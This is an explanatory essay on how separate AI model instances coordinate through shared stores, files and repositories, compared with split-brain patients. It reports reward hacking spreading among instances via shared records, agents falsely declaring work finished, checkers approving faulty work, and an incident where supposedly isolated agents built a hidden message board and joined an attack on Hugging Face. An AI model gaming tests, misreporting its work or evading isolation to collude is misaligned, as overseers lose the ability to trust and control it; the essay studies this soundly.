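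The test with a filled store confirms this. The researchers put both halves into the store before the run began and tried four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. All four found and used the missing value. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had never written anything in 100 runs of the original main study, succeeded in all 50 runs of each version. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 of 50 runs in one version and all 50 in the other.

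A model's tier in its maker's range poorly predicted its performance. GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's lowest-tier model in the test, read another instance's entry in 45 of 49 runs, while Google's Pro model never did. Most of the pattern recurred in the second version, but GPT-5.4 mini read another instance's entry in only 7 of 28 valid runs, compared with 26 of 49 in the original.

### Same name, no shared work

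Counting reads of other instances' entries can make coordination look more common than it is. The second researcher also ran the experiment with new wording, and by this count GPT-5 nano seemed to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs. But it solved the joint task in none of them, and its instances never listed the keys, so they could not have seen that another instance's entry existed.

Most of these reads were accidental, because the instances often saved their results under the same generic names, such as "calc" or "temp". One would write a value under "calc", another would overwrite it, and the first would then read back the wrong number. In 61 of the 76 reads counted as access to another's entry, the reader had earlier written under the same key. Only 2 of the 17 runs included a read of another's entry under a key that the reader had never written.

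In the GPT-6 Astra run, the instance that read 77 instead of its own 52 made the same kind of read. Here the similarity between copies caused a mistake, because they chose the same name for different things. To tell an accidental read from useful coordination, researchers have to check whether the reader needed the value and whether it affected the answer.

### Notes to oneself or messages to others

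Even when an instance reads something useful in the store, this does not show that another instance meant to send a message. GPT-6 Astra's instances saved their halves equally often whether or not another instance could read them, as one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves. But the instructions were identical in both conditions, so an instance could not tell whether its store was private. The equal rates therefore do not rule out that some instances wrote with a possible reader in mind.

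Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the instances' written reasoning from the original version. Of 381 paired instances that read another's entry in the main study, 21 had mentioned another worker or someone to ask. Fourteen were instances of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of which expected to find the missing value "in the cache from another worker". None of GPT-6 Astra's 100 instances mentioned anyone. The reasoning shows little sign of deliberate signalling, although written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model.

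The tasks made coordination easier than usual. They supplied the names C_A and C_B, so both instances had the same label for the missing value before they looked at the store. In the original version, 396 of the 615 reads of another instance's entry used a name from the task text. The runs were also short, the arithmetic was simple, and all four instances were copies of one model.

The results also depended on the experimental setup. With the second researcher's own wording, GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell to 13 of 50. Those runs also used a lower reasoning setting, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

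Reply formats caused some failures that had nothing to do with coordination. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote text before its command, and in one set of runs the software rejected such replies, which invalidated all 50 runs. A more lenient rule would have accepted 308 of the 309 rejected replies. In another set, GPT-5.4 lost 49 of 50 runs because it put several commands in one reply. It had never done this in the original version, which accessed the model through a different service.

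### Agreement without a message

Two instances can also act together without any store. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told pairs of instances that they were playing a one-round game against a copy of the same model. The instances could not communicate, and each could only read the payoff table and choose.

Similarity can help when a game rewards matching choices. Suppose two copies each independently choose option A with probability p and option B otherwise. They match with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.9, they match 82% of the time, compared with 50% if each chooses at random. But if the game rewards different choices, the same preference means they succeed only 18% of the time. Identical copies that choose independently, with nothing to distinguish one from the other, cannot differ more than half the time, whatever the value of p.

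The results partly follow this pattern. On a scale where 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst and 0 is a standard benchmark for players who cannot communicate, most models scored above 0 in games that rewarded matching choices. In games that rewarded different choices, several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two strongest models, scored at least 0.86 in those games too. Its instances may have used their positions as Player 1 and Player 2 to choose differently, although Sinishaw and colleagues write that the instances had no player number to break the tie.

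None of this requires information to pass between instances. Let X be a random number that only one instance receives, and let Y be the other instance's answer. If there is no channel between them, Y is independent of X, so the mutual information I(X; Y), the number of bits that Y gives about X, is zero. This holds however similar the copies are and however often they agree on questions that both can answer. To test for transmission, an experimenter can change X and see whether Y changes. In the digit-sum task, the right answer changes with the partner's number, so repeated success shows that information has passed between the instances.

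In most practical settings, transmission and similarity work together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests several models on a game in which one player can send the other a single bit. The players know they have a partner, but their moves are their only link. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light that Bob sees. Bob guesses the animal, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. The light carries enough information for a perfect score, but only if both players give it the same meaning. Alice can instead remove the wall between them for a 5-point deduction, which guarantees a total of 5. Either player can also end the game for a score of one point or less.

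In one version of the experiment, each instance wrote a program with a strategy for both roles. The researchers then paired Alice's half of one program with Bob's half of another.

| Model | Average score with other instances of itself | Average score with other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
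| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Abrahamsson and colleagues cite this work as showing that leading models coordinate well with copies of themselves and poorly with others. This holds for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in this game, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse with itself. The figures in the middle column come from only three pairings of programs per model, so a few unlucky choices could have changed them a lot. Averaged over the five models, scores with other instances of the same model were higher in six of the nine games, equal in two and slightly lower in one. Shared weights help when they lead every instance to the same convention, but not when the model picks a different one each time.

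Instances that played move by move, without writing a program, also failed to make good use of being copies. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical instance, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. The rest of the time it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal Alice had seen.

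A shared instruction worked much better. The researchers told every model to avoid signals whose meaning could just as well be reversed. In a test of four models, every pair, including pairs of different models, then chose to remove the wall and scored 5. The instruction in their contexts gave the models a common policy that their weights had not provided.

### Measuring coordination in a group

With more than two instances, it is harder to tell whether a group is coordinating or just doing many similar things at once. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a way to measure the difference. Ten instances of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. They knew they were in a group, but not how large it was. They exchanged no messages and never saw each other's guesses. Their only link was the feedback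 they all received after each round, which was whether the total was too high or too low.

If all ten guess the same number, the total is always a multiple of 10, so they can never reach a target of 187. They also overshoot. For example, when everyone moves from 25 to 12, the total drops from 250 to 120. To succeed reliably, they have to respond differently to the same feedback.

Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several parts carry together but not separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a bell rings only if the results differ. Either coin alone gives no information about the bell, while the two together determine it. One of Riedl's tests applies this idea to the group's error V, the gap between the total and the target, and each instance's contribution X:

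S = I(V now; V next) − the sum of I(X now; V next) over all instances.

If S is positive, the current group error predicts the next one better than the sum of the separate predictions from individual contributions. Riedl compares S with its value in shuffled data because common feedback can make instances move together without finer coordination, much as a film did for patients' hemispheres. One shuffle mixes up which instance made which guess, and another disrupts the timing between the instances' guesses.

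Riedl tried three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The first gave only the game's instructions, the second added a personality for each instance, and the third also told the instances to think about what others might guess. S was above the shuffled baseline with all three. With the third prompt, the guesses of small subsets of a group also began to predict that group's next error, which Riedl interprets as a shift from a collection of individuals to an integrated group. But the groups did not solve the task significantly more often.

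The evidence for synergy is also weaker than the pooled results suggest. On the test above, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a 5% significance threshold, fewer than expected by chance, so the finding depends on combining hundreds of groups. The results also depend on choices in the analysis. On a related test that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, groups with the third prompt showed no synergy against one baseline but were the only ones to show it against a stricter one.

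Riedl warns that synergy is not a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness, since very simple systems can have it. A positive score would show that the group's behaviour has a structure that its members do not have separately, but not that the group is a single agent with goals of its own.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

A shared store can also spread bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave instances programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the instances not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. Instances in teams knew they had teammates and could open a shared file of code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually marked as accepted or rejected. Some teams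 also had a chat.

Working alone, instances of GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty and no teammate could have influenced them. Vaid traced most of this cheating to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone instances received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and no such sentence. Many copies had responded to the same sentence in the same way, which could easily look like a habit spreading between them.

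Later rounds provide evidence of real transmission. Of the instances that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In further experiments, Vaid planted the record and changed one feature at a time, so similarity can't explain the differences. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Most instances still cheated even though the approval was no longer valid, perhaps because the record had shown them a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 instances that then saw them also cheated.

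The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 instances, each of which could see the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted instance cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest instances posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of instances with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the problems, because only the planted instance cheated on a second problem. The planted records are therefore better evidence than this gap that one instance's work changed what another did.

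Two other experiments tested whether the habit would carry over to a new problem with an empty record. When instances continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh instance took over with only the first instance's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The weights were the same throughout, so most of the effect depended on the first instance's context, and little passed through the notes.

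## Deployed systems in which instances work through shared files

Companies already run groups of instances that work on one program for days or weeks without access to each other's contexts. Most public knowledge of these systems comes from the engineers who built them. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described one of the simplest. He had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions for a processor.

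Whenever an instance finished a task, its session ended and a new one began with only the standing instructions in its context. Sixteen instances ran at a time, and the project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. If all 16 ran without a break, the average session lasted just under three hours. The project cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session.

### Claiming a task and merging the work

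The instances shared a repository, a folder of code in which a program called git records every change. Each instance worked on its own copy and sent its changes to the shared repository when it finished.

An instance claimed a task by adding a small text file, called a lock file, to a folder named "current_tasks". An instance that wanted to work on if-statements might have named the file "parse_if_statement.txt". If two instances added that file at the same time, each in its own copy of the repository, the first to send it to the shared repository succeeded. Git rejected the second because the shared repository had changed since that instance last copied it. The second instance then had to fetch the new version, where it found the task taken and picked another.

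The two claims collide only if both instances give the task the same name. If one chose a different name, such as "if_parser.txt", git would keep both files, and both instances might do the same work. The copies' tendency to choose the same names led to an overwritten result in the arithmetic experiment, but it would help with lock files.

After finishing a task, an instance fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its lock. Git automatically merges changes to different parts of the code, but someone has to resolve conflicting changes to the same lines. Such conflicts were frequent, and Carlini found that the instances could handle them. He gave the instances no leader and no way to send messages, and each usually took what he calls the "next most obvious" problem. The lock files are close to messages, since their only purpose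 is to keep others away, but otherwise the instances coordinated by stigmergy, because each built on the code it found.

Merging gave an instance the others' code but didn't show whether the combined code still worked, so the instances ran tests. If a test passed before a merge and failed after it, an instance could tell that the combined changes had broken something, without knowing who had made them or why. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to keep such changes out of the shared code.

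He also noticed that instances could spend hours running tests, so he gave them the option of running a random 1% or 10%. Each instance's sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could recognize when something had stopped working, but the samples differed between instances. If 16 instances each independently drew 10% of the tests, together they would cover about 81% of them on average (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

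The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can build the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it compiles run more slowly than those compiled by GCC, a long-established compiler, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. On one family of processors, it also relies on GCC for a small part of Linux that runs at start-up. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language, reviewed the code and, according to Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*, compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

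### Sixteen repairs of one bug

Dividing the work was easy while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. When nearly all of them passed, each instance took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

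Carlini doesn't explain why the lock files failed to prevent this. They probably failed because locks can only divide up tasks that the instances can already tell apart. If a build stops at its first serious fault, the instances can't see the second until one of them fixes the first. While one instance held a lock on that bug, the other fifteen would have had nothing to do if they respected it.

His solution was a test that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, which already compiled the kernel correctly, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, an instance could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. Halving the number of candidate files each time would find one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten rounds. Different instances had different files, so they found different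 bugs and could fix them at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another technique.

The random selection put the instances in different situations, so they no longer all made the same choice. But Carlini came up with this method, rather than the instances. He writes that most of his effort went into designing the tests and environment that let the instances work without him. So although nobody assigned the tasks, a person was still adjusting the system when coordination failed.

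Shared repositories have since had to handle far more traffic. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. At the September rate, a change that takes an hour to write would, on average, have to be compatible with about 1,250 others merged during that hour. The company found that git had become a bottleneck and replaced it with its own system, Scion, in five months.

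### One job in shifts

Instances can also work one after another. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, compares this to engineers working on a project in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The "harness" is the software that runs the model and gives it tools.

When Anthropic asked for a complete web application in a one-sentence prompt, instances tended to fail in two ways. An instance would try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, leaving no explanation. The next instance had to guess what had happened and spent a long time getting the basic application working again. Later in a project, an instance would see that a lot had been done and declare the job finished, even though working code is poor evidence of what is still missing.

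Anthropic's solution was to have the first session prepare records for all the others. That session wrote a progress file, started a git history and listed the features the application needed (over 200 in one example), all marked as failing. Each later session worked on a small part, then updated the records and left the code in good order. AI Engineer (2026), a conference website, adds that the team kept the feature list in a structured data format because its models were less likely to overwrite a list in that form.

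The version history shows what changed, but in a progress file an instance can also record what it tried and why it gave up. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, gives an example from a project in which Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing a program to model the afterglow of the Big Bang. The instance might note that one numerical method failed on the equations and that it had switched to another. The finished code contains only the second method, so without the note a later instance might try the first one again. Mishra-Sharma warns that successive sessions do repeat failed approaches in this way.

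A wrong note can be worse than a missing one, because the next instance has less reason to investigate. If one instance marks a broken feature as passing, later ones will probably skip it. A follow-up by Anthropic in early 2026 found that instances confidently praised their own mediocre work, so this is a real risk. In one test, a single instance built a program for making video games that looked reasonable at first, but the characters did not respond to the controls.

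In the follow-up, a separate instance checked the work by clicking through the program as a user would. The builder and the checker communicated by writing files for each other. Early versions of the checker found real faults but explained them away and approved the work. The checker became reasonably strict only after several rounds of revised instructions, and it still missed some bugs.

An accurate note can still mislead a later instance. For part of Mishra-Sharma's project, the instance tested its program with only one set of values for the properties of the universe. A progress file that reported good accuracy then would have been correct for those values, but a later instance could easily have assumed the program was accurate for all values.

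How much a system depends on the notes also varies with the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be running out of context, so Anthropic's engineers regularly replaced the running instance with a fresh one that was given a handoff file. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineers let it continue in one long session while software summarized the earlier parts.

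SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a newer Anthropic feature called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and stored memories from several agents, then reorganizes the memories. It can find a mistake that recurs across sessions, which no single instance could notice. But if the review draws a wrong conclusion, every instance that uses the memory will receive it.

### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, also first ran its instances without a leader, but they coordinated badly. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) says that all the instances had equal status and shared one file. Each was supposed to read what the others were doing, claim a task and update the file. A lock prevented two instances from changing it at once.

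Agents held the lock for too long or did not release it at all. Some failed while holding it, some tried to acquire a lock they already had, and others changed the file without holding the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's later and fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the figure at one to three and adds that more detailed instructions did not help.

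One lock can do this even if each agent needs it for only part of a task. Suppose each agent needs the lock for a fraction h of the time it takes to complete a task, not counting time spent waiting. Since only one agent can hold the lock at a time, the group can never do more work than 1/h agents working without waiting, however many join. An output equal to that of two or three agents would fit an h between a third and a half. To keep all 20 busy, h could be at most a twentieth. In Carlini's system, each task had its own lock, so an instance that failed to release one would have blocked only that task.

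Without a lock, two agents can open the same version of a file and each add a line, and whichever saves last can erase the other's line. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that a file-based task tracker lost updates made at the same time, while Sarkar's own tool, which only adds entries to a log, lost none. With Sarkar's tool, the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero.

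Lin's team tried letting agents read the file freely but rejecting an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. Git uses much the same rule to reject outdated changes. The team found the rule more reliable than the lock, but the agents now made small, safe edits and none took responsibility for the difficult tasks, and work went on for long periods without progress.

So the team added a planner. In the first version, the planner wrote a plan, a lead agent gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. No round could end until the slowest worker finished. The team then had one agent plan, supervise and merge. That agent stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and reported that it had finished when it had not.

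In the final design, a planner writes no code. It creates tasks and can hand part of the project to another planner, which can do the same. Each worker has its own copy of the repository and does not communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it writes a report on what it did, what it found and any concerns, and the system sends this to the planner that set the task. The planner still does not see the worker's context, but because the report is addressed to a particular planner, the design is less purely stigmergic than Carlini's.

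With planners in place, hundreds of agents wrote a web browser of over a million lines in about a week. At its peak, the system recorded about 1,000 changes an hour. Lin says the browser was not meant for outside use and that the team expected flaws in its code.

Planners did not stop agents from converging on the same fault. When Lin's team required every change to be free of errors, one small mistake could hold up the whole project, and many agents would abandon their own tasks and get in each other's way trying to fix it. The team responded by tolerating a low, steady rate of errors and recommending a clean-up before release. Carlini had instead made his checks stricter. Strict checks may do little harm with 16 instances, but with hundreds there is nearly always an error somewhere to draw them away from their own tasks.

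### Why it is hard to tell what did the work

Carlini and Lin provide strong evidence that instances with separate contexts can build large programs together, since both published the code. Their reports of failure are also fairly credible, because companies that sell these tools have little reason to exaggerate the problems. Instances do not always need someone to set up a medium for them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a shared medium and organized through it.

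It is much harder to tell from such accounts which channel mattered. Carlini's instances had lock files, merged code, test results and notes. They also had identical weights and instructions, which could have led them to write compatible code without any exchange. He reports no run with one of these removed, whereas Abrahamsson and colleagues made only the store private and saw joint success disappear. The model also mattered, since Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

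Lin's accounts have the same limitation. The team changed roles and instructions along with the locks, so the improvement can't be credited to the planner alone, and Carlini's smaller group managed without a planner. In Anthropic's follow-up, the engineer cut the harness back drastically, then could not match its earlier results or tell which parts had been essential, and so began removing one part at a time. The arrival of a new model partway through complicated even these tests.

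These projects may also have succeeded because most of their tasks could be kept separate. *ParallelPilot* (2026) found that 11 of 14 people who ran several coding agents divided their work so that the agents would not touch each other's output. One of the users had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested what happens when tasks can't be kept apart. They assembled 85 pairs of requests. One request in each pair came from an existing set of coding tasks, and an AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, wrote most of the others. The two requests in a pair called for conflicting changes to the same code, although a single solution could satisfy both. For example, one person might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters,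 while another wants the option of reversing the order. A change made for either request might replace the same line and ignore the other request.

One instance of Claude Opus 4.8 given both requests satisfied both in 62% of cases. Two instances working at the same time, each with one request and unaware of the other, did so in 16%. In another 70 pairs, where the two pieces of code had to fit together but did not conflict, the rates were 86% and 57%. Mediratta and colleagues had discarded any conflicting pair that an automatic merge could solve, so 16% is not an estimate of how often ordinary teamwork succeeds. But the model and the requests were the same in both arrangements, so the gap measures how much splitting the job between two contexts lowered the success rate.

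Telling the instances about each other made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Their messages usually covered the right things, such as the code they both had to change. But some instances read the messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then built something else.

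## Where the comparison between hemispheres and model instances holds and fails

Hardly anyone has compared split-brain patients with AI instances directly. One exception is a reader's comment under Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025), an essay about what counts as an individual AI. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the comment from the reader's notes. It suggests that the hemispheres keep cooperating after surgery because a lifetime of learning together lets each predict what the other will do. An AI model that learns to hand parts of a job to its own instances might likewise learn to act as part of a larger agent. Its instances might then keep cooperating even if engineers set them to police each other. The comment ends with doubt about how far the analogy holds.

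A shared past can explain why two hemispheres want similar things, but neither can predict a fact that only the other has. J.W.'s hemispheres were connected for 25 years before his surgery, yet afterward he performed at chance when comparing digits shown in opposite visual fields. The comment also leaves out glances, cues and surviving nerve pathways. As the reader would predict about policing, Anthropic's early checker did approve faulty work, but it may just have been lenient.

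Nobody has given patients and instances the same test, so the comparisons in this table are inferences from separate experiments.

| Point | Hemispheres after surgery | Instances with a shared store | Does the comparison hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing the outside channel | Locking the monkeys' heads lowered their accuracy | Making the store private ended joint success | Yes |
| Receiving the signal | A frown helps if the patient can guess again | An entry helps if the instance looks again | Yes |
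| False signs of integration | A bow and arrow combined on paper | Two instances saving under the same name | Yes |
| Authorship | A frown has no label | Entries had no author's name | Yes, though software can add names |
| Capacity | About one bit per frown | Thousands of bits per page | No |
| Timing | The body sends feedback constantly | A file has no effect until an instance opens it | Only partly |
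| Place of action | One body | Many places at once | No |
| Common origin | A shared life | The same trained weights | Only partly |
| Number and kind | Two, with different abilities | Any number, nearly alike | No |

### The same tests and the same mistakes

Gazzaniga's head restraint and the private store each removed a channel, which showed what information it had carried. The result with the store is clearer because GPT-6 Astra's instances had no other way to pass information, while the monkeys could still use their eyes.

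Neither test shows that anyone meant to send a message. Abrahamsson and colleagues, following earlier work on learning agents, distinguish a signal that contains information about its sender from one that changes what its receiver does. Removing the channel tests whether the signal changes what the receiver does. A signal can also reach its receiver without helping it much. For example, J.W. sensed something odd about the unexpected 9s but never said "nine".

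In both the red-or-green test and the shared store, the useful signal came after the first chance to use it, so coordination depended on whether the rules allowed a second guess or a second look. An experimenter who accepts only first answers could wrongly conclude that no channel exists.

Observers can just as easily see coordination where there is none, as they did with the drawing of a bow and arrow and the entries that GPT-5 nano's instances overwrote. Researchers exposed both mistakes by looking for a result that required information to pass between the two sides, which was a drawing of a skyscraper in the first case and the right answer to the joint task in the second.

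Unsigned signals also make it easy to mistake another's work for one's own. L.B. called himself antisocial after his right hemisphere had given several thumbs-down signs. The instance that found 77 where it had saved 52 noted that the "cached" value was incorrect, as if its own notes had gone wrong. Among the instances that read another's entry, only 21 mentioned another worker, and 20 of those did so before seeing any entry but their own, so they were probably guessing from the wording of the task. An engineer can solve this by recording an author for every entry, but patients can't label their signals this way.

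### What a file can carry

A 500-word note has about 3,000 characters, and English carries very roughly one bit of information per character because it is so predictable. Sending the note by frowning or not frowning once a second would take about 50 minutes. Unlike a frown, a note can also give reasons.

Still, a note leaves out most of what passes from one step to the next inside an instance. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes this internal transfer. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It stores intermediate results for each token, and later steps use them. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's best, the step that follows the first 100 tokens has 64,000 links to earlier results (8 × 80 × 100), and each link carries 128 numbers.

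Some of these results work like plans. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", and researchers found an internal representation of "rabbit" before Claude began the line. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a different model taking over after the words "His hunger". It would receive the words but not the plan, so it might end the line with "habit" instead.

If the same model takes over, much less is lost. Given the whole transcript, a new instance repeats essentially the same computations and rebuilds nearly the same internal results, probably including "rabbit". Two instances therefore differ mainly in the text they have. Engineers can come close to reconnecting them by putting both transcripts into one context, as long as both fit, but surgeons can't do the equivalent for two hemispheres. Sharing one context can matter a lot, since one instance given both of Mediratta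 and colleagues' conflicting coding requests did far better than two instances given one each.

Beckmann and Butlin also tested whether the stored results affect behaviour independently of the words. In a conversation where Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, had drifted into describing itself as conscious, they edited the stored results for its earlier replies without changing the text. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original results and a "language model" every time with the edited ones. This is a small test on one model, but it suggests that sharing text works as well as it does because identical weights turn the same text into the same internal results.

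The difference in timing is weaker than the difference in capacity. A patient cannot help feeling their neck turn, while a file can go unread or change just after an instance reads it. But software can insert each new entry into every instance's context as soon as it appears. Engineers mostly choose not to do this because hundreds of instances would fill each other's contexts with irrelevant updates.

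### One body and many workplaces

If one hand turns a tap on and the other turns it off, the conflict is immediately visible, and the tap ends up either on or off. Two instances can each work on a private copy of a program for an hour, one adding a feature and the other deleting the code it needs. The conflict appears only when they merge their work. If the instances are sending emails or placing orders, there may be no merge, and both actions will stand.

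Coordination is harder with more instances. Two hemispheres form one pair, but n instances form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 120 for Carlini's 16 instances and 32,640 for a network of 256. The hemispheres also begin with a division of labour, since usually only the left one speaks, so they seldom compete to answer aloud. Carlini's instances had no such difference, and all 16 repaired the same bug.

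Hemispheres and model instances also differ in the kind of history they share. Before surgery, the hemispheres spent years processing the same events and adjusting to each other, and afterward patients could improve their cues with practice. Two new instances have the same weights and training but no memory of working together. Unless someone keeps notes, any convention they settle on will be lost when their sessions end.

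In some situations, copies may gain from knowing that they are alike. Kulveit gives an argument from evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two copies each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an instance expects the other to match its choice with probability q, it can expect 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from cheating. Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Causal decision theorists reply that one copy's choice doesn't change the other's, so cheating scores higher whatever the other does.

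Models do not reliably coordinate better when they know their partner is an identical instance. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 this about its partner, it mostly gave up a safe option and sent signals that carried no information. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless gives several reasons to expect AI systems to be unusually good at coordinating across instances. A reader replied that this holds mainly for groups that engineers designed to work together, such as teams of coding agents. The evidence so far supports the reader's view, since even coding teams needed locks, tests and planners.

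### What would correspond to the subcortical routes

Separate model instances have three possible counterparts to the nerve pathways that survive below the cortex: the program that runs them, a shared prompt and shared weights.

The running program is the closest match, because instances can affect each other through it. In Lin's system, it delivers a worker's report to a planner. It can also link instances without passing on any content. In the private-store test, the program let every running instance take one step before any took the next, so a slow reply from one delayed the other three, but the missing number never got through. A shared spending limit would have a similar effect, since one instance could use up the money and stop the rest. J.W.'s hemispheres seemed to share a limit of this kind.

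A shared prompt makes instances behave alike without passing information between them. If a prompt tells 16 instances to write dates with the year first, their date formats will match. An engineer can show that no message was involved by changing one instance's copy of the prompt. That instance will write dates differently, and the others won't change unless they see its work. The prompt acts like the film that made activity in patients' two hemispheres rise and fall together.

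Model instances share weights, but the weights stay fixed while the instances run, so one instance can't use them to pass on what it learns. The shared weights do make it likely that two copies will choose the same file name or misread an instruction in the same way. In this respect, they are more like the hemispheres' shared upbringing than a nerve pathway between them.

The prompt and the weights can both become channels between instances if the system updates them. If software rewrites the prompt after each session using what the last instance found, the prompt is a shared store. If a company trains its next model on old transcripts, information passes from past instances to future ones, though slowly and in one direction. Engineers who want to know whether two instances are separate should therefore ask what can change the prompt and the weights, and how often.

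Model instances can also keep a link that people have overlooked, as V.P.'s surgeons overlooked some of her callosal fibres. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the link was a cache of software packages. According to Abrahamsson and colleagues, the instances noticed traces of each other's downloads there and turned part of the cache into a message board. In its investigation, METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A forgotten channel is easier to find than a few live fibres in a brain, because an engineer can search the logs.

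### One agent, several, or no definite number

Philosophers have begun to ask which part of an AI system, if any, could be a mind. None of their proposals was developed with split-brain patients in mind, so applying them to a team of AI instances that share files extends them beyond their original scope.

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to "quasi-agents", which behave as if they had beliefs and desires. Each one belongs to a thread, meaning a conversation and its memory. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the abstract model as a candidate because it never changes during a conversation and its running copies behave too differently to share one set of beliefs. He also rejects the individual machine, because one conversation can move between data centres and one machine can serve many conversations. He thinks the thread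 is real all the same. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his example of an online shopping cart, which exists even though it runs on hardware around the world.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count one mind for each model's part in a conversation, because a model that takes over cannot use the previous model's stored results. They also take seriously the idea that minds correspond to personas, the stable characters that a model adopts. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the links between steps are too weak to support a lasting subject. He thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness are the computation behind a single token and the hardware that runs the model.

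Different views give very different counts for Carlini's compiler project. There were nearly 2,000 quasi-agents if each session counts as a thread, but there may have been one if a persona belongs to the model as a whole. On Birch's view, there could have been a separate candidate for every token.

The shared store makes surprisingly little difference to these counts where experience is concerned. If an engineer disconnects two instances from their common folder, there are still two threads, and a shared persona that made the instances one mind before still does. Only a view like Hurley's makes the folder relevant. The two-people objection is strong here, because colleagues who edit the same document have richer exchanges than many instances do, and nobody thinks those colleagues share experiences. Nobody knows whether instances have experiences at all, but if they do, a common folder is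 weak evidence that two of them share any.

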